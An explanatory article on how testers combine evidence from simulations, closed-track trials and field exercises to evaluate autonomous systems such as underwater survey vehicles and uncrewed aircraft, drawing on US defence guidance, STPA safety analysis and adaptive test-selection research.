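# Testing autonomous systems by combining evidence from many test events

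## What is tested, and why no single test is enough

An autonomous system is a machine that pursues a delegated task in the physical world without a person continuously at the controls. Examples include driverless cars, undersea vehicles that navigate on their own, and some military drones. Before people rely on such a machine, testers have to find out what it can do, in which conditions, and how often it fails. They gather evidence through planned test events, which range from a batch of computer simulations to a field exercise with real crews. They then combine the results into one judgement and revise it as new evidence arrives and the system changes. Much of the public guidance comes from the US military, especially the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

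### Autonomy and AI

Testers need to distinguish autonomy from artificial intelligence (AI), though people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to perform that task. A self-driving cargo vehicle might choose its route with hand-written rules and interpret its camera images with machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following explicit rules. It might also use no machine learning and still be autonomous. Testers can score the image software by itself, but they also have to test the whole vehicle, because safe delivery also depends on its brakes, its other sensors and the people around it.

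In the talk *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems*, David Scheidt (2016) sorted unmanned vehicles by the job left to the operator. The operator of a remotely controlled vehicle is like a pilot flying a plane, and the operator of an automatic vehicle is like a pilot setting an autopilot. The operator of an autonomous vehicle is like a commander who gives a pilot objectives and leaves the flying to the pilot.

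Such definitions have proved awkward to apply to real programmes. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre itself counted several hundred that did. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe this in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research body that works for the US government. They acknowledge that budgets or politics may explain some of the silence. They propose looking for decisions, by asking whether the machine uses information from its surroundings to set goals or constraints, to work out what situation it is in, or to choose its next action. A machine that does any of these within a task needs special attention from testers, whatever its makers call it.

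### Two kinds of testing, and what they are for

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building a system and is meant to find faults and measure technical progress. Operational testing puts typical users into realistic missions to judge whether the system is effective and suitable. In a live developmental test, a vehicle might drive round a closed track where the testers control everything it meets. In an operational test, the same vehicle might join a wargame or training exercise alongside its intended operators and other units. To make cybersecurity testing realistic, the people and equipment that take part under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) may include network administrators and the help desk.

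The purpose of both is to establish trustworthiness, the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system for a stated use. Trust, by contrast, is an operator's attitude, and it can differ between two operators of the same machine. A Pentagon working group made this distinction in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), and warned that operators misuse a system they trust too much and leave idle a system they trust too little. Good test results can help operators trust a system to the right degree, though experience, training and personality also affect their trust.

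The Department of Defense's guidebook puts effective performance first among the ingredients of trustworthiness. It adds safety, security, reliability, and less familiar qualities, such as whether people can understand the system and whether the system can report problems it cannot handle. Testers therefore need to establish where the system works, where it fails, and where nobody yet knows whether it works. The last category stays large for two arithmetic reasons.

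### Too many situations

A system's operating conditions are the range of weather, terrain, traffic, threats and other factors it has to work in. Coverage is the share of those conditions that the tests give information about. The guidebook lists ten weather factors, including temperature, humidity, wind, sun angle and visibility. Terrain factors include vegetation, structures, obstacles and snow. Operating conditions also include pedestrians, animals, friendly units and enemies.

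Suppose a tester chooses twenty factors and allows each only three levels, such as low, medium and high. That gives 3^20, or 3,486,784,401, combinations, and testing them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about 6,600 years. Each further factor triples the total, so 26 factors give about 2.5 trillion combinations. These ordinary assumptions are enough to reach the Department of Defense's estimate that the number of conditions and scenarios is likely to be in the range of billions to trillions.

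Even this count understates the number of tests needed. Three levels may be too few, since glare might blind a camera only within a narrow band of sun angles. The Department of Defense working group pointed out that an autonomous system's decision can depend on what happened earlier in the mission, and that the same input can lead to more than one outcome. One trial of each combination would then not be enough.

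A system can be tested even if it has too many possible operating conditions to try them all. Engineers test an ordinary aircraft at selected combinations of speed, altitude and weight, then use physics to predict what happens between them. Components based on machine learning may have no underlying physical model to support such predictions. This is why Porter and colleagues treat generalising from tested to untested conditions as the first core challenge. They argue that testers must know how a system makes its decisions before they can infer anything about untested scenarios, which they cannot do if the system is a black box whose inner workings are hidden from them.

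Simulation partly solves the problem of having too many scenarios to test. Fast computers can run autonomy software through trillions of simulated scenarios, but only because the simulation simplifies the world. This reduces fidelity, which is how closely a test reproduces real use. According to the Department of Defense, methods that examine many circumstances give up accuracy, while the most accurate methods, such as operational tests, are too slow and costly to examine many. Every method faces this trade-off, which is the main reason to combine them.

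### Failures too rare to see

Instead of testing every combination, a tester might run realistic missions under conditions that match the operating profile, which is how often each set of conditions will occur in real use. The tester would then need to know how many missions without a failure are enough to show that failures are rare.

Let p be the chance that any one mission fails. The chance that it succeeds is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent missions all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the n at which a system with failure rate p would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

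(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is approximately 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions takes about 30,000 missions without a failure. At ten missions a day, that is more than eight years. A field exercise of twenty missions without failure rules out only failure rates above about 14% at the same confidence. The 95% describes the test procedure, under which a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in twenty.

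Good systems are also likely to fail this demonstration. A vehicle that fails on average once in 20,000 missions is twice as reliable as the target, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 missions without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure passes such a vehicle more often, but it needs about 47,000 missions to support the same conclusion.

All of this assumes that the missions are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the conditions are representative of real use, and each assumption is easy to break. Ten vehicles that run the same software through the same storm share their weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than ten independent trials. Developers may update the software weekly or even daily, and strictly speaking the count of missions restarts with each update unless someone can show that the old results still apply. Missions completed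 without failure in a dry summer give little information about how the system will perform in snow. Driverless-car companies can at least accumulate mileage on the roads where their cars will work, but military testers can rarely do the equivalent, because real use involves an enemy looking for weaknesses. Scheidt called statistical analysis of autonomous systems in adversarial conditions invalid without an accurate model of how the adversary thinks.

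The two obstacles also make each other worse. Suppose the tester does complete 30,000 missions without a failure, and some hazardous condition occurs in 1 mission out of 1,000. The system will have met that condition about thirty times, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 10% under that condition. A system with an excellent average could still fail in one of every twenty encounters with the hazard, and it would have about a one in five chance of passing all thirty.

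### What the operator used to do

Both obstacles predate autonomous systems. The Department of Defense working group called it a misguided assumption that existing software has been exhaustively tested and contains no errors. The gaps in testing were very often tolerable because a person was at the controls. A driver who has never seen a flooded underpass can still stop and turn round, even though nobody tested the car there.

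The working group observed that certifiers often assume an operator can make up for a system's brittleness, meaning its inability to cope with errors or new situations. The operator monitored the system, shut it down if necessary and recovered from failures. In twentieth-century aviation, examiners could assess the aircraft and the crew separately because the crew supplied nearly all the intelligence. Without an operator, testers must also assess the system's own ability to cope with untested conditions. This is the hardest thing to test because, by definition, nobody can list those conditions in advance.

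Written requirements also have gaps. Military planners leave many assumptions out of their descriptions of how a system will operate because human crews can infer them, but an autonomous system's designers and testers need them spelled out.

Keeping a person nominally in charge recovers only part of what is lost. The Department of Defense notes that in missile defence, the operator may have so little time to respond that they either cannot act or trust the system blindly. A vehicle that stops at roadworks and calls a remote operator avoids that problem but requires more testing, which has to cover the vehicle by itself, the vehicle under the operator's control, the handover between the two, and what happens when the operator doesn't answer.

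### From cumulative evidence to an end-to-end process

The idea of accumulating evidence throughout a system's development took shape at the Pentagon in the mid-2010s. An Air Force study had concluded in 2010 that engineers could build highly autonomous systems but lacked the methods to certify them. The working group's 2015 strategy made "cumulative evidence" one of its five research goals. The group wanted ways to record, combine and reuse results from early research through developmental and operational testing, so that the final tests would have fewer factors to examine. It admitted that effective methods for doing this had yet to be found.

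In the 2016 talk, Scheidt, a participant in the group from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, spread the group's goals across the engineering process. Scheidt said research was still needed on how to combine field experience, controlled experiments and mathematical proofs into one argument, and added that testing continues after the operational test for systems that keep learning. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses likewise concluded that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system might face.

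In the 2020 IDA roadmap, Porter and colleagues argue that testers still have to follow the basic procedure of identifying the system's tasks, measurable outcomes, the conditions that may affect those outcomes, and a set of test points from which to draw inferences. They propose a less conventional approach for systems too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They would treat such a system like a medical resident, approving its least risky capability first, under supervision, while recording what it would have done with the riskier ones. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, held workshops on testing autonomy in 2015, 2019 and 2022 to collect problems and good practice, according to its *Autonomous Systems* page. The guidebook it planned to publish in 2024 appeared in September 2025.

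The end-to-end process in that guidebook starts with the requirements, which must state what decisions the system has to make, what it needs to know to make them, and how to tell a good decision from a bad one. Testers then start with a single component, such as a target detector and its camera, and run large batches of cheap simulated trials to find where it works and where it fails. They drop conditions in which the component will clearly fail or easily succeed, and use expensive, high-fidelity tests on the informative ones that remain. If the realistic results disagree with the simulation, they look for the flaw in the model, fix it and rerun the batch. If the results agree, they add components or widen the conditions and repeat the process until they are testing the complete system in realistic operations. They gather the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the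 system is fit for a stated use, which whoever is responsible for certification uses to decide whether to approve it. The evidence may not need to be as strong if an onboard monitor can override unsafe decisions. After approval, further checks establish whether the models behind the system still match its surroundings.

The Department of Defense concedes that the process is complex, needs expert staff and produces a lot of data to manage. It expects savings on later repairs and failures to far outweigh these costs, but its description of the process contains no figures to support that.

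The guidebook's process is advisory. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explained in a webinar that in Pentagon practice, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks cover how to do it. The binding procedures for operational testing of autonomous systems are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The guidebook carries the label "not a directive", and the Department of Defense does not claim in it that the methods guarantee success or include every useful one.

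## Breaking a mission and a system into tasks that can be tested

To start with small pieces, as recommended in the end-to-end process, testers divide the mission into tasks, such as reaching an area or identifying an object, and the machine into functions, such as sensing and planning. A test event can then examine one or two functions during one task under stated conditions.

In an invented example, a ship launches an autonomous underwater vehicle to survey a square of seabed two kilometres on a side, ten kilometres away. The vehicle has to reach the area, follow a search pattern while avoiding obstacles, classify the objects it finds as dangerous (old mines) or harmless (rocks and rubbish), and return with its report. Its sonar covers a strip 100 metres wide, so the pattern has twenty lanes of two kilometres each. Including the journeys out and back, the vehicle travels 60 kilometres,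 which takes about 8 hours and 20 minutes at two metres a second. The battery lasts twelve hours, and the crew wants two hours of charge left at the end. That leaves 100 minutes for detours and second looks at doubtful objects.

### Dividing the mission

Testers using the Department of Defense's guidebook begin by working out what the system must do, where, when, how and with whom. The objective here is a map that marks every dangerous object, and the tasks are the four listed above. The conditions include currents, silt, boulders, fishing nets and passing ships. The partners are the crew that launches and recovers the vehicle, the analyst who reads its report, and other vessels nearby.

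For each task, testers fill in the guidebook's entries for decisions, knowledge and scoring criteria, along with the range of conditions. For the classification task, the vehicle must decide whether to label an object dangerous, label it harmless or go back for a second look. It needs the object's size and shape, the noise level of the sonar image, the remaining charge and the number of unsearched lanes. Testers could score the share of dangerous objects it misses, the share of harmless objects it reports as dangerous, and the minutes it spends on second looks. The conditions might run from flat sand to dense boulders. If a second look takes five minutes, the vehicle can take at most twenty. Testers need that limit to judge whether a vehicle that goes back to every object is being careful or wasting its battery.

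A machine may have freedom in some tasks and none in others, so Porter and colleagues define autonomy task by task. In their example of clearing a minefield, a machine might choose its own path and identify the mines but leave a person to decide whether to disarm them. They call decisions about goals executive, decisions about situations perceptual, and decisions about actions procedural. The survey vehicle makes an executive decision when it abandons a lane to save charge, a perceptual one when it labels an echo as a rock, and a procedural one when it turns left round the rock. Testers can usually judge procedural decisions by whether the vehicle reaches its goal, but executive and perceptual decisions need their own measures.

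A first test plan for the survey vehicle might contain these rows:

| Task | Function | Condition | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | Sensing and navigation | Strong cross-current | Distance from the intended starting point on arrival |
| Follow the search pattern | Planning | Wreck across one lane | Share of seabed covered, closest approach to the wreck |
| Classify objects | Perception | Dense boulders | Dangerous objects missed, false alarms |
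| Return with the report | Planning and control | Battery draining faster than expected | Charge left at the ship, completeness of the report |

Estimating the chance of mission success from task results is a separate problem, because success in one task can depend on how the previous one went.

### Dividing the machine

The functions in the second column follow a common engineering division into sensors, perception, planning and control. Military testers often instead use the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making, which largely matches this division.

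In the observe stage, the vehicle's sensors turn sound, pressure and motion into data. Testers measure noise, calibration and the effect of silt or depth, and check whether the vehicle detects a failing sensor. In the orient stage, software combines the data with a stored chart and the mission settings to form a picture of the surroundings. Testers vary those starting settings, for example by loading an outdated chart, to see how much the mission depends on them. In the decide stage, the vehicle has to settle conflicts. For example, the search pattern may require it to go straight while obstacle avoidance requires a turn and the battery level requires a return to the ship. In the act stage, testers examine whether the thrusters and fins hold the vehicle steady, how often they fail, and which currents are too strong for them.

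The guidebook also uses an undersea vehicle to illustrate the loop. The vehicle observes and acts through contact with the water, but it orients and decides entirely in software. Testers can therefore simulate the ocean and run that software through many environments before launching a vehicle.

Testing a single stage with perfect inputs can make the system look better than it is. Suppose the planner always leaves three metres between the vehicle and an obstacle, and passes every test in which it receives exact, immediate positions. At sea, the position data arrives two seconds late. At two metres a second, the vehicle is then four metres past the position the planner is using, so it can hit an obstacle despite the three-metre margin. Testers can measure the delay in the observe stage and add it to the planner's tests.

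Dividing the machine into parts also helps testers find the cause of a failure. If the vehicle passes over a mine without reporting it, the sonar may have missed the mine, the perception software may have labelled it a rock, or the planner may have skipped a second look to save charge. Each fault needs a different repair, but the mission result is the same. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that testers therefore cannot establish dependable decision-making from mission results alone, and need instruments inside the machine to record what it perceived, how it reasoned and what it selected. Their paper came out soon after two Teslas on Autopilot struck stationary fire engines and an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Investigators had to determine whether such crashes came from broken hardware, faulty software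 or a deliberate design choice.

The OODA loop is less useful for deciding how large a task should be. Porter and colleagues prefer a theory of problem-solving by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in which a task consists of a starting state, a goal state and the procedures that lead from one to the other. For the survey vehicle, a state might be "lane seven half finished, five hours of charge, unknown object ahead", and the procedures might be to continue, turn or take a second look. Both avoiding a single rock and completing the whole survey can be described this way, and the description records how far the vehicle has got through the task.

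### How the machine does the task

The way a system does a task can matter to allies, bystanders and commanders, so the guidebook recommends deriving further requirements from it. The survey vehicle would meet a requirement that mentioned only the end state even if it crossed a ferry route just below the surface to arrive on time, or surfaced among fishing boats before finishing the map. Further requirements might include a minimum depth under shipping routes, a message to the crew before the vehicle surfaces, and a fixed order of lanes so that the crew knows roughly where it is.

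These requirements need conditions, because an action that is right in one situation can be wrong in another. Surfacing on a low battery is sensible in open water but dangerous beneath a ship, and a tester who checked only whether the vehicle "surfaces when the battery is low" would pass it in both cases.

### Scoring a decision apart from its luck

The outcome of a decision does not always reflect its quality. Suppose a wreck blocks the survey vehicle's lane. Based on the sonar data, going through a gap in the wreck has a 10% chance of getting the vehicle caught, while going round has a 1% chance but takes ten minutes longer. If the vehicle has an hour of spare charge, going round is the better choice. Yet a vehicle that takes the gap will get through nine times out of ten, and one that goes round may get caught in a net that no sensor could have detected.

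If testers scored only the outcomes, they would need about 100 runs of each choice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they compare the choice with the information the vehicle had at the time, they can identify the mistake from the log of a single run. This method relies on the 10% and 1% being roughly right, and those figures have to come from other tests or experts. One logged mistake also gives little information about how often the vehicle makes it.

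Most goals don't have such clear probabilities. Porter and colleagues point out that a mission can fail because the machine chose the wrong goal or because it pursued the right goal badly, and that early choices can limit later ones. They recommend measuring progress during the mission, and compare this to American football, where yards gained are a better measure of a single play than the final result. In the survey, testers could record the area covered and the charge left after each lane. Continuous measures like these provide more statistical information than a pass or a fail. They can also mislead, because a vehicle can cover more seabed per hour by hurrying past doubtful objects, so testers need to consider them alongside the classification results.

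Expert review is another way to judge goals. Instructors who certify people in military tactics ask a student to explain a questionable decision, because the reasons predict how the student will perform elsewhere better than the result does. Reviewers can do the same with a machine only if they can inspect its decisions, and a record of the vehicle's track alone is not enough for that.

To assess perceptual decisions, testers need ground truth, the real state of the world at the moment of the decision. In the survey, they might place dummy mines at measured positions. Porter and colleagues report that testers often fail to record ground truth well enough, particularly in operational tests that last for days. Testers must also choose which errors to count. If 10 out of 1,000 objects are dangerous, software that labels everything harmless is 99% accurate but finds none of the dangerous objects.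 A label can also be correct but too vague, as when the vehicle reports a mine as "metal object". Porter and colleagues warn that the standard method of counting hits, misses and false alarms does not fully fit categories that overlap or form a hierarchy.

### Starting from the accidents

Mission decomposition starts with what the machine should do, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with what people want to prevent. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it covers accidents in which every part works as designed but a person or program gives the wrong command for the situation.

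The guidebook takes the method's four steps from a handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. For the survey vehicle, the steps might be as follows.

1. The analysts list the losses that matter, such as a collision with a ship, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the vehicle rising into a ship's path. They turn each hazard into a constraint on the system.
2. They draw the control structure, which includes the crew, the vehicle's software, the thrusters, the commands that pass down between them and the information that comes back up.
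3. They take each command and look for unsafe ways to give it or fail to give it. For "surface", the vehicle might not give the command when the battery is nearly empty, might give it with a ship overhead, might give it too late, or might stop the ascent too soon and hover at the depth of a ship's hull.
4. They work out how each of these could happen. The vehicle might surface under a ship because the software had switched off the upward-facing sonar to save charge.

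The last step adds a task missing from the original four, which is to check the water above before surfacing. Testers can now write a requirement for it and design a test.

A landing example in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) shows how the parts of a system can together cause an accident even when each behaves reasonably. An uncrewed aircraft approaches with little fuel. It is slipping sideways through the air at altitude, and its software takes this as evidence of a strong crosswind at the landing site and abandons the landing. The remote operator could force it to land but sees no reason to, because the crosswind reported from the ground is acceptable and the operator expects the aircraft to land. The aircraft doesn't send the operator its own crosswind estimate. When the operator asks for another landing, the software abandons that one too.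 A search for failed components would not find the cause, because none has failed.

Ryan Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used STPA on a test programme for the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that first flew under the control of machine-learning software in July 2023. Engineers had trained neural networks in simulation to command the aircraft's acceleration, roll rate and throttle. They had also added protections. The aircraft clipped excessive commands and switched the networks off if its speed or altitude passed a limit, the networks could disable themselves, and a remote pilot could take over at any time. The analysts assumed that the networks might do anything at any moment, and asked whether the protections would be sufficient.

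They found that the command limiters checked each command separately, which allowed dangerous combinations of commands that were acceptable one by one. The limiters also did not account for earlier commands, so they could let through a series of growing swings. Because the team could not easily change the limits at which the aircraft switched off the networks, they could test that protection only by pushing the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" when the networks were not in control. According to the abstract of the pair's 2023 conference paper, which appears in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the scripted manoeuvre for handing control back to a person also introduced risks.

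According to the guidebook, the analysis uncovered 50 further safety-critical issues in all and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures, even though the aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. Tests of the neural networks alone would have missed the gaps described above, because they are in the limiters, the display and the handover.

The analysis took three sessions of four, five and two days, two of which included training. Bowers and Thomas recommend five days or more for a detailed analysis, with testers, operators and system specialists present. They also recommend doing the analysis during design. The design was already fixed by the time of the flight tests, so the team had to use heavy-handed procedures to deal with some problems.

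The count of 50 is evidence that the earlier reviews had missed a lot. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the same experts might also have found some of the issues in another eleven days of ordinary review. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) compares the methods more directly. Specialists from NASA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the aviation regulators of the United States, Europe and Brazil applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. The project then compared both sets of findings with problems that had emerged in service and that neither group of analysts had known about. The specialists found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. Thomas also helped to write the STPA handbook,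 so a comparison by people with no stake in the method would carry more weight.

STPA does not produce probabilities, and its quality varies with the skill of the analysts. Testers can use it to identify an ascent beneath a ship as something to examine, but they need other evidence to estimate how often the vehicle would attempt one. Analysts can also apply STPA to a machine's internal parts. Hobbs and colleagues (2022) did this for formation flight under neural-network control, covering the internal parts of the uncrewed wingman as well as its exchanges with the lead pilot and the ground station.

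### How many tests the division can save

Some conditions affect only part of a machine. The sun at certain angles can blind a driverless car's camera, but it doesn't affect the brakes. Amersbach (2020) bases a method for testing automated driving on this fact in *Functional Decomposition Approach*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The tester divides the driving function into independent layers, defines the interfaces between them, and sets criteria for each layer. The tester then assigns each condition to the layers it influences and generates separate tests for each layer.

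Suppose ten factors affect the survey vehicle's performance and each has four levels. Testing every combination on the whole vehicle takes 4^10, or 1,048,576, tests. Now suppose four of those factors affect only perception, four affect only planning and control, and two affect both. If perception is tested separately from planning and control, each part has six relevant factors and needs 4^6, or 4,096, tests. The total is 8,192 tests, 1/128 of the number for the whole vehicle.

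The reduction in tests is smaller once the tester allows for perception errors. The planner must handle wrong labels and late positions, so its tests need a seventh factor, the size of the perception error. With four levels of error, the planner needs 16,384 tests and the total rises to 20,480, so the reduction falls to a factor of about 51.

Amersbach calculated that the method could reduce the number of test cases for automated driving by a factor of up to about 100. The reduction depends strongly on how thoroughly the tests must cover combinations of conditions and on how many levels the tester divides each condition into. The calculation covers only the number of tests and does not establish that separate tests would find the same faults as tests of the whole car. Exhaustive testing would also remain impractical, because for twenty factors with three levels each, a hundredfold reduction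 would only shorten the testing from 6,600 years to 66.

### Where the divisions break down

Some requirements are too poorly written to divide into tasks, and adding detail to them gives testers more items to test without correcting the requirement. The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while it grasps a tool. If engineers without expertise in autonomy write this requirement in detail, they may require the arm both to grasp the tool and never to touch an object. They may also list objects to avoid, but the list cannot include everything that might enter the workspace. If they instead delete every behaviour that seems untestable, only a broad goal remains, and neither the designer nor the tester can work out what decisions the arm should make.

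Testers can also overlook tasks that people do without thinking. Porter and colleagues observe that a sixteen-year-old taking a driving test needs only a brief eye examination, because examiners can assume that human vision works and that the candidate wants to stay alive. Examiners can assume neither about a driverless car. Porter and colleagues suggest starting with how examiners certify people for a job, identifying everything the examiners take for granted, and testing the machine on those abilities explicitly. This reduces the number of missing tasks, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

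Even a complete list of functions may not show how those functions affect each other. For example, an underwater vehicle's acoustic communications may interfere with its sonar, so both can work well in separate tests but poorly when they run together. Testers have to add combined tests for such pairs, which requires them to suspect the connection first.

Dividing a system into perceiving, reasoning and selecting is hardest when it has no internal boundaries between them. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI methods do not separate cleanly into these functions, and that people often don't either. A neural network that learns to convert sonar signals directly into fin movements may never produce a label such as "rock" for a tester to check. Porter and colleagues describe a related problem with systems that learn a long task from a single signal, such as winning a game. Testers can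 evaluate such a system in smaller pieces if it sets intermediate goals, but they need far more tests of the complete task if it only chooses one action after another.

Testers can still divide such a machine's mission into tasks. They can start the survey vehicle at the edge of the search area, place a wreck in its path and measure how much seabed it covers. But if it fails to report a mine, they may not be able to tell whether it mistook the mine for a rock or turned away before its sonar had a clear view.

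## Choosing each test from the results of the last

Perception tests for the survey vehicle involve six factors at four levels each, or 4,096 combinations of conditions. Computers can simulate all of them overnight, but the crew might have boat time for only forty runs at sea. Testers can use the simulated results to choose those forty.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the testers follow the cycle in the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* and begin by simulating each combination a hundred times with a dummy mine on the seabed. The software finds the mine almost every time in 2,900 combinations, such as flat sand in clear water, and almost never in 700, such as dense boulders under heavy silt. In the remaining 496, it finds the mine only some of the time. The testers record the 700 as limits on where the vehicle can work and choose their forty runs from the 496.

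The simulation predicts 28 finds in those forty runs, but the vehicle makes only 17. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, so the testers look for a flaw in the model. They discover that the simulated silt produces too little sonar noise. They correct the noise level and rerun the whole batch, because the correction could change any of the results. Some combinations that looked safe are now in the uncertain group. Once the simulated and real results agree, the testers add the planner or a rougher seabed and begin another cycle.

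A weakness of this procedure is that testers use the simulation to decide where to check it. If the model is wrong about the 2,900 easy combinations, none of the forty runs will reveal the error. The guidebook's point that tests with a foregone result produce little useful evidence applies only if the result really is foregone. Testers can guard against this weakness by reserving a few runs for combinations drawn at random from the discarded ones. If the vehicle actually failed in 20% of such runs, five would have a 67% chance of including at least one failure.

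### What each kind of test contributes

These are the main kinds of test in the guidebook, with the questions that each leaves open.

| Kind of test | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis | Analysts prove a property of the algorithm or design mathematically | Whether the mathematical model matches the machine |
| Context-independent testing | A program searches the source code for inputs that lead to unacceptable outputs | Whether those inputs ever occur in use |
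| Fast simulation | The autonomy software runs through simulated missions faster than real time | Effects that the simulation leaves out |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The software runs on the vehicle's intended computer, connected to a real-time simulation | How real sensors and machinery behave |
| Operator simulators | People direct the simulated vehicle from simulated controls | How they act when the danger is real |
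| Mixed live and simulated | The real vehicle meets simulated targets or threats | How its sensors respond to real ones |
| Closed track | The real vehicle meets objects and events that the testers control | Situations that nobody thought to arrange |
| Exercise | Typical users employ the vehicle in a realistic mission with other units | Most conditions, because exercises are few |

Testers use processor-in-the-loop tests to find out whether the system makes decisions in time. A planner that takes a tenth of a second on a laboratory workstation might take two seconds on the survey vehicle's small computer, and a fast simulation might not show the difference.

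Scheidt argued that a simulation needs at least as much detail as the vehicle's reasoning software uses, and that it can be simple because this software usually works with abstractions. For example, a planner that receives only the message "obstacle, thirty metres ahead" can be tested without a realistic picture of the obstacle, although the perception software that produces the message needs one.

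### Selecting the conditions

In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors together according to a plan that lets them separate the effects afterwards. A full factorial design includes every combination of the chosen levels. When that takes too many tests, testers run a fraction of the combinations, but *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) points out that they then cannot separate some of the effects. Suppose the testers vary current, silt and depth between low and high, and run the standard half of the eight combinations. If the vehicle does worse in deep water, they cannot tell whether depth is responsible or whether the effect of current depends on silt.

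Combinatorial testing looks for failures that occur when a few conditions coincide. A t-way test set includes every combination of levels for every group of t factors. Four factors with three levels each have 81 full combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of levels. Nine tests chosen at random have a 35% chance of missing any given pair. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so the method remains practical for large systems.

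However, those nine tests include only a third of the three-factor combinations. They may also miss a pair of conditions that causes a failure one time in ten, because most pairs appear only once or a few times in such a set. Lanus and colleagues add that testers must already know the factors and divide continuous ones into levels, and that a failed test does not necessarily show which combination caused the failure.

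Testers can also search for the boundary between success and failure. If the survey vehicle holds its course in a current of 0.5 metres per second but loses it at 1.5, they test it at 1 metre per second next, then keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. Seven tests locate the boundary to within 1 centimetre per second, provided there is only one boundary and repeated tests give the same result. At sea, where results vary, they would have to repeat each test.

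In adversarial search, a program looks for the conditions in which the system does worst. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps the scenarios that caused the most trouble, combines and alters them, and tests the new scenarios. Scheidt rated genetic algorithms as highly efficient but unpredictable, and random sampling as fair but inefficient. He also described criticality testing, which concentrates on faults that the controller could resolve but that would end the mission before a person could step in. In his example, 4.17 seconds of computer testing covered every combination of failures that could cause a catastrophe within one second.

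Scheidt compared how much of the test space several methods explored. Random sampling and four-way testing each explored 13%, three-way testing and criticality testing each explored 6%, and two-way testing explored 3%. Criticality testing is meant to leave most of the space unexplored, and his slides do not give the number of tests run or faults found, so the percentages are not enough to rank the methods.

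### Letting a statistical model choose

In a sequential design, testers choose each test after seeing the earlier results. Most recent research automates the choice with a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the outcome in untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The surrogate should direct testers to conditions where the success rate is uncertain, rather than those where only the next outcome is. If a hundred trials have already shown that the survey vehicle finds half the mines in moderate silt, another trial there will add little information, even though its outcome is unpredictable.

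Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, measured how many trials this saves. They ran a robot arm through 2,331 real trials, covering every feasible combination of object position, table height and camera position for three tabletop tasks. They then replayed the testing with a limit of 100 trials per task and compared the surrogate's predictions with the full record. After 30 random trials to initialize the surrogate, adaptive selection typically matched the best accuracy of random selection with 20 to 40 fewer trials, though random selection also performed well. The experiment varied only three factors. The researchers suggest that adaptive selection could save more trials when there are more factors, but they have not shown this.

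Some adaptive methods look for failures instead of an accurate overall picture. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a substitute that is easier to test, such as a simulation, to guide a small number of tests on the real system. It selects scenarios unlike those already tested, predicts which of them will make the real system fail, runs a varied batch and updates its predictions. Across tasks in driving, grasping and walking, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. In thirty tests on a four-legged robot, about 60% revealed failures and about 20% revealed severe ones, compared with 50% and none for a rival method. These figures are averages from only two repetitions.

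A search that rewards only failures tends to find the same failure repeatedly. When Parashar and colleagues ran their driving-image test without the steps that encourage variety, the share of tests that revealed failures rose from 24% to 32%, but their measure of how widely the failures were spread fell from 0.78 to 0.48. An engineer would usually learn more from the smaller, more varied set of failures.

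The substitute also has to resemble the real system. Using it clearly improved the search on the driving images, where its correlation with the real system was about 0.5, but made little difference on a driving-planner task, where the correlation was about 0.15. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) also treats this mismatch as a fundamental problem for testing with substitutes.

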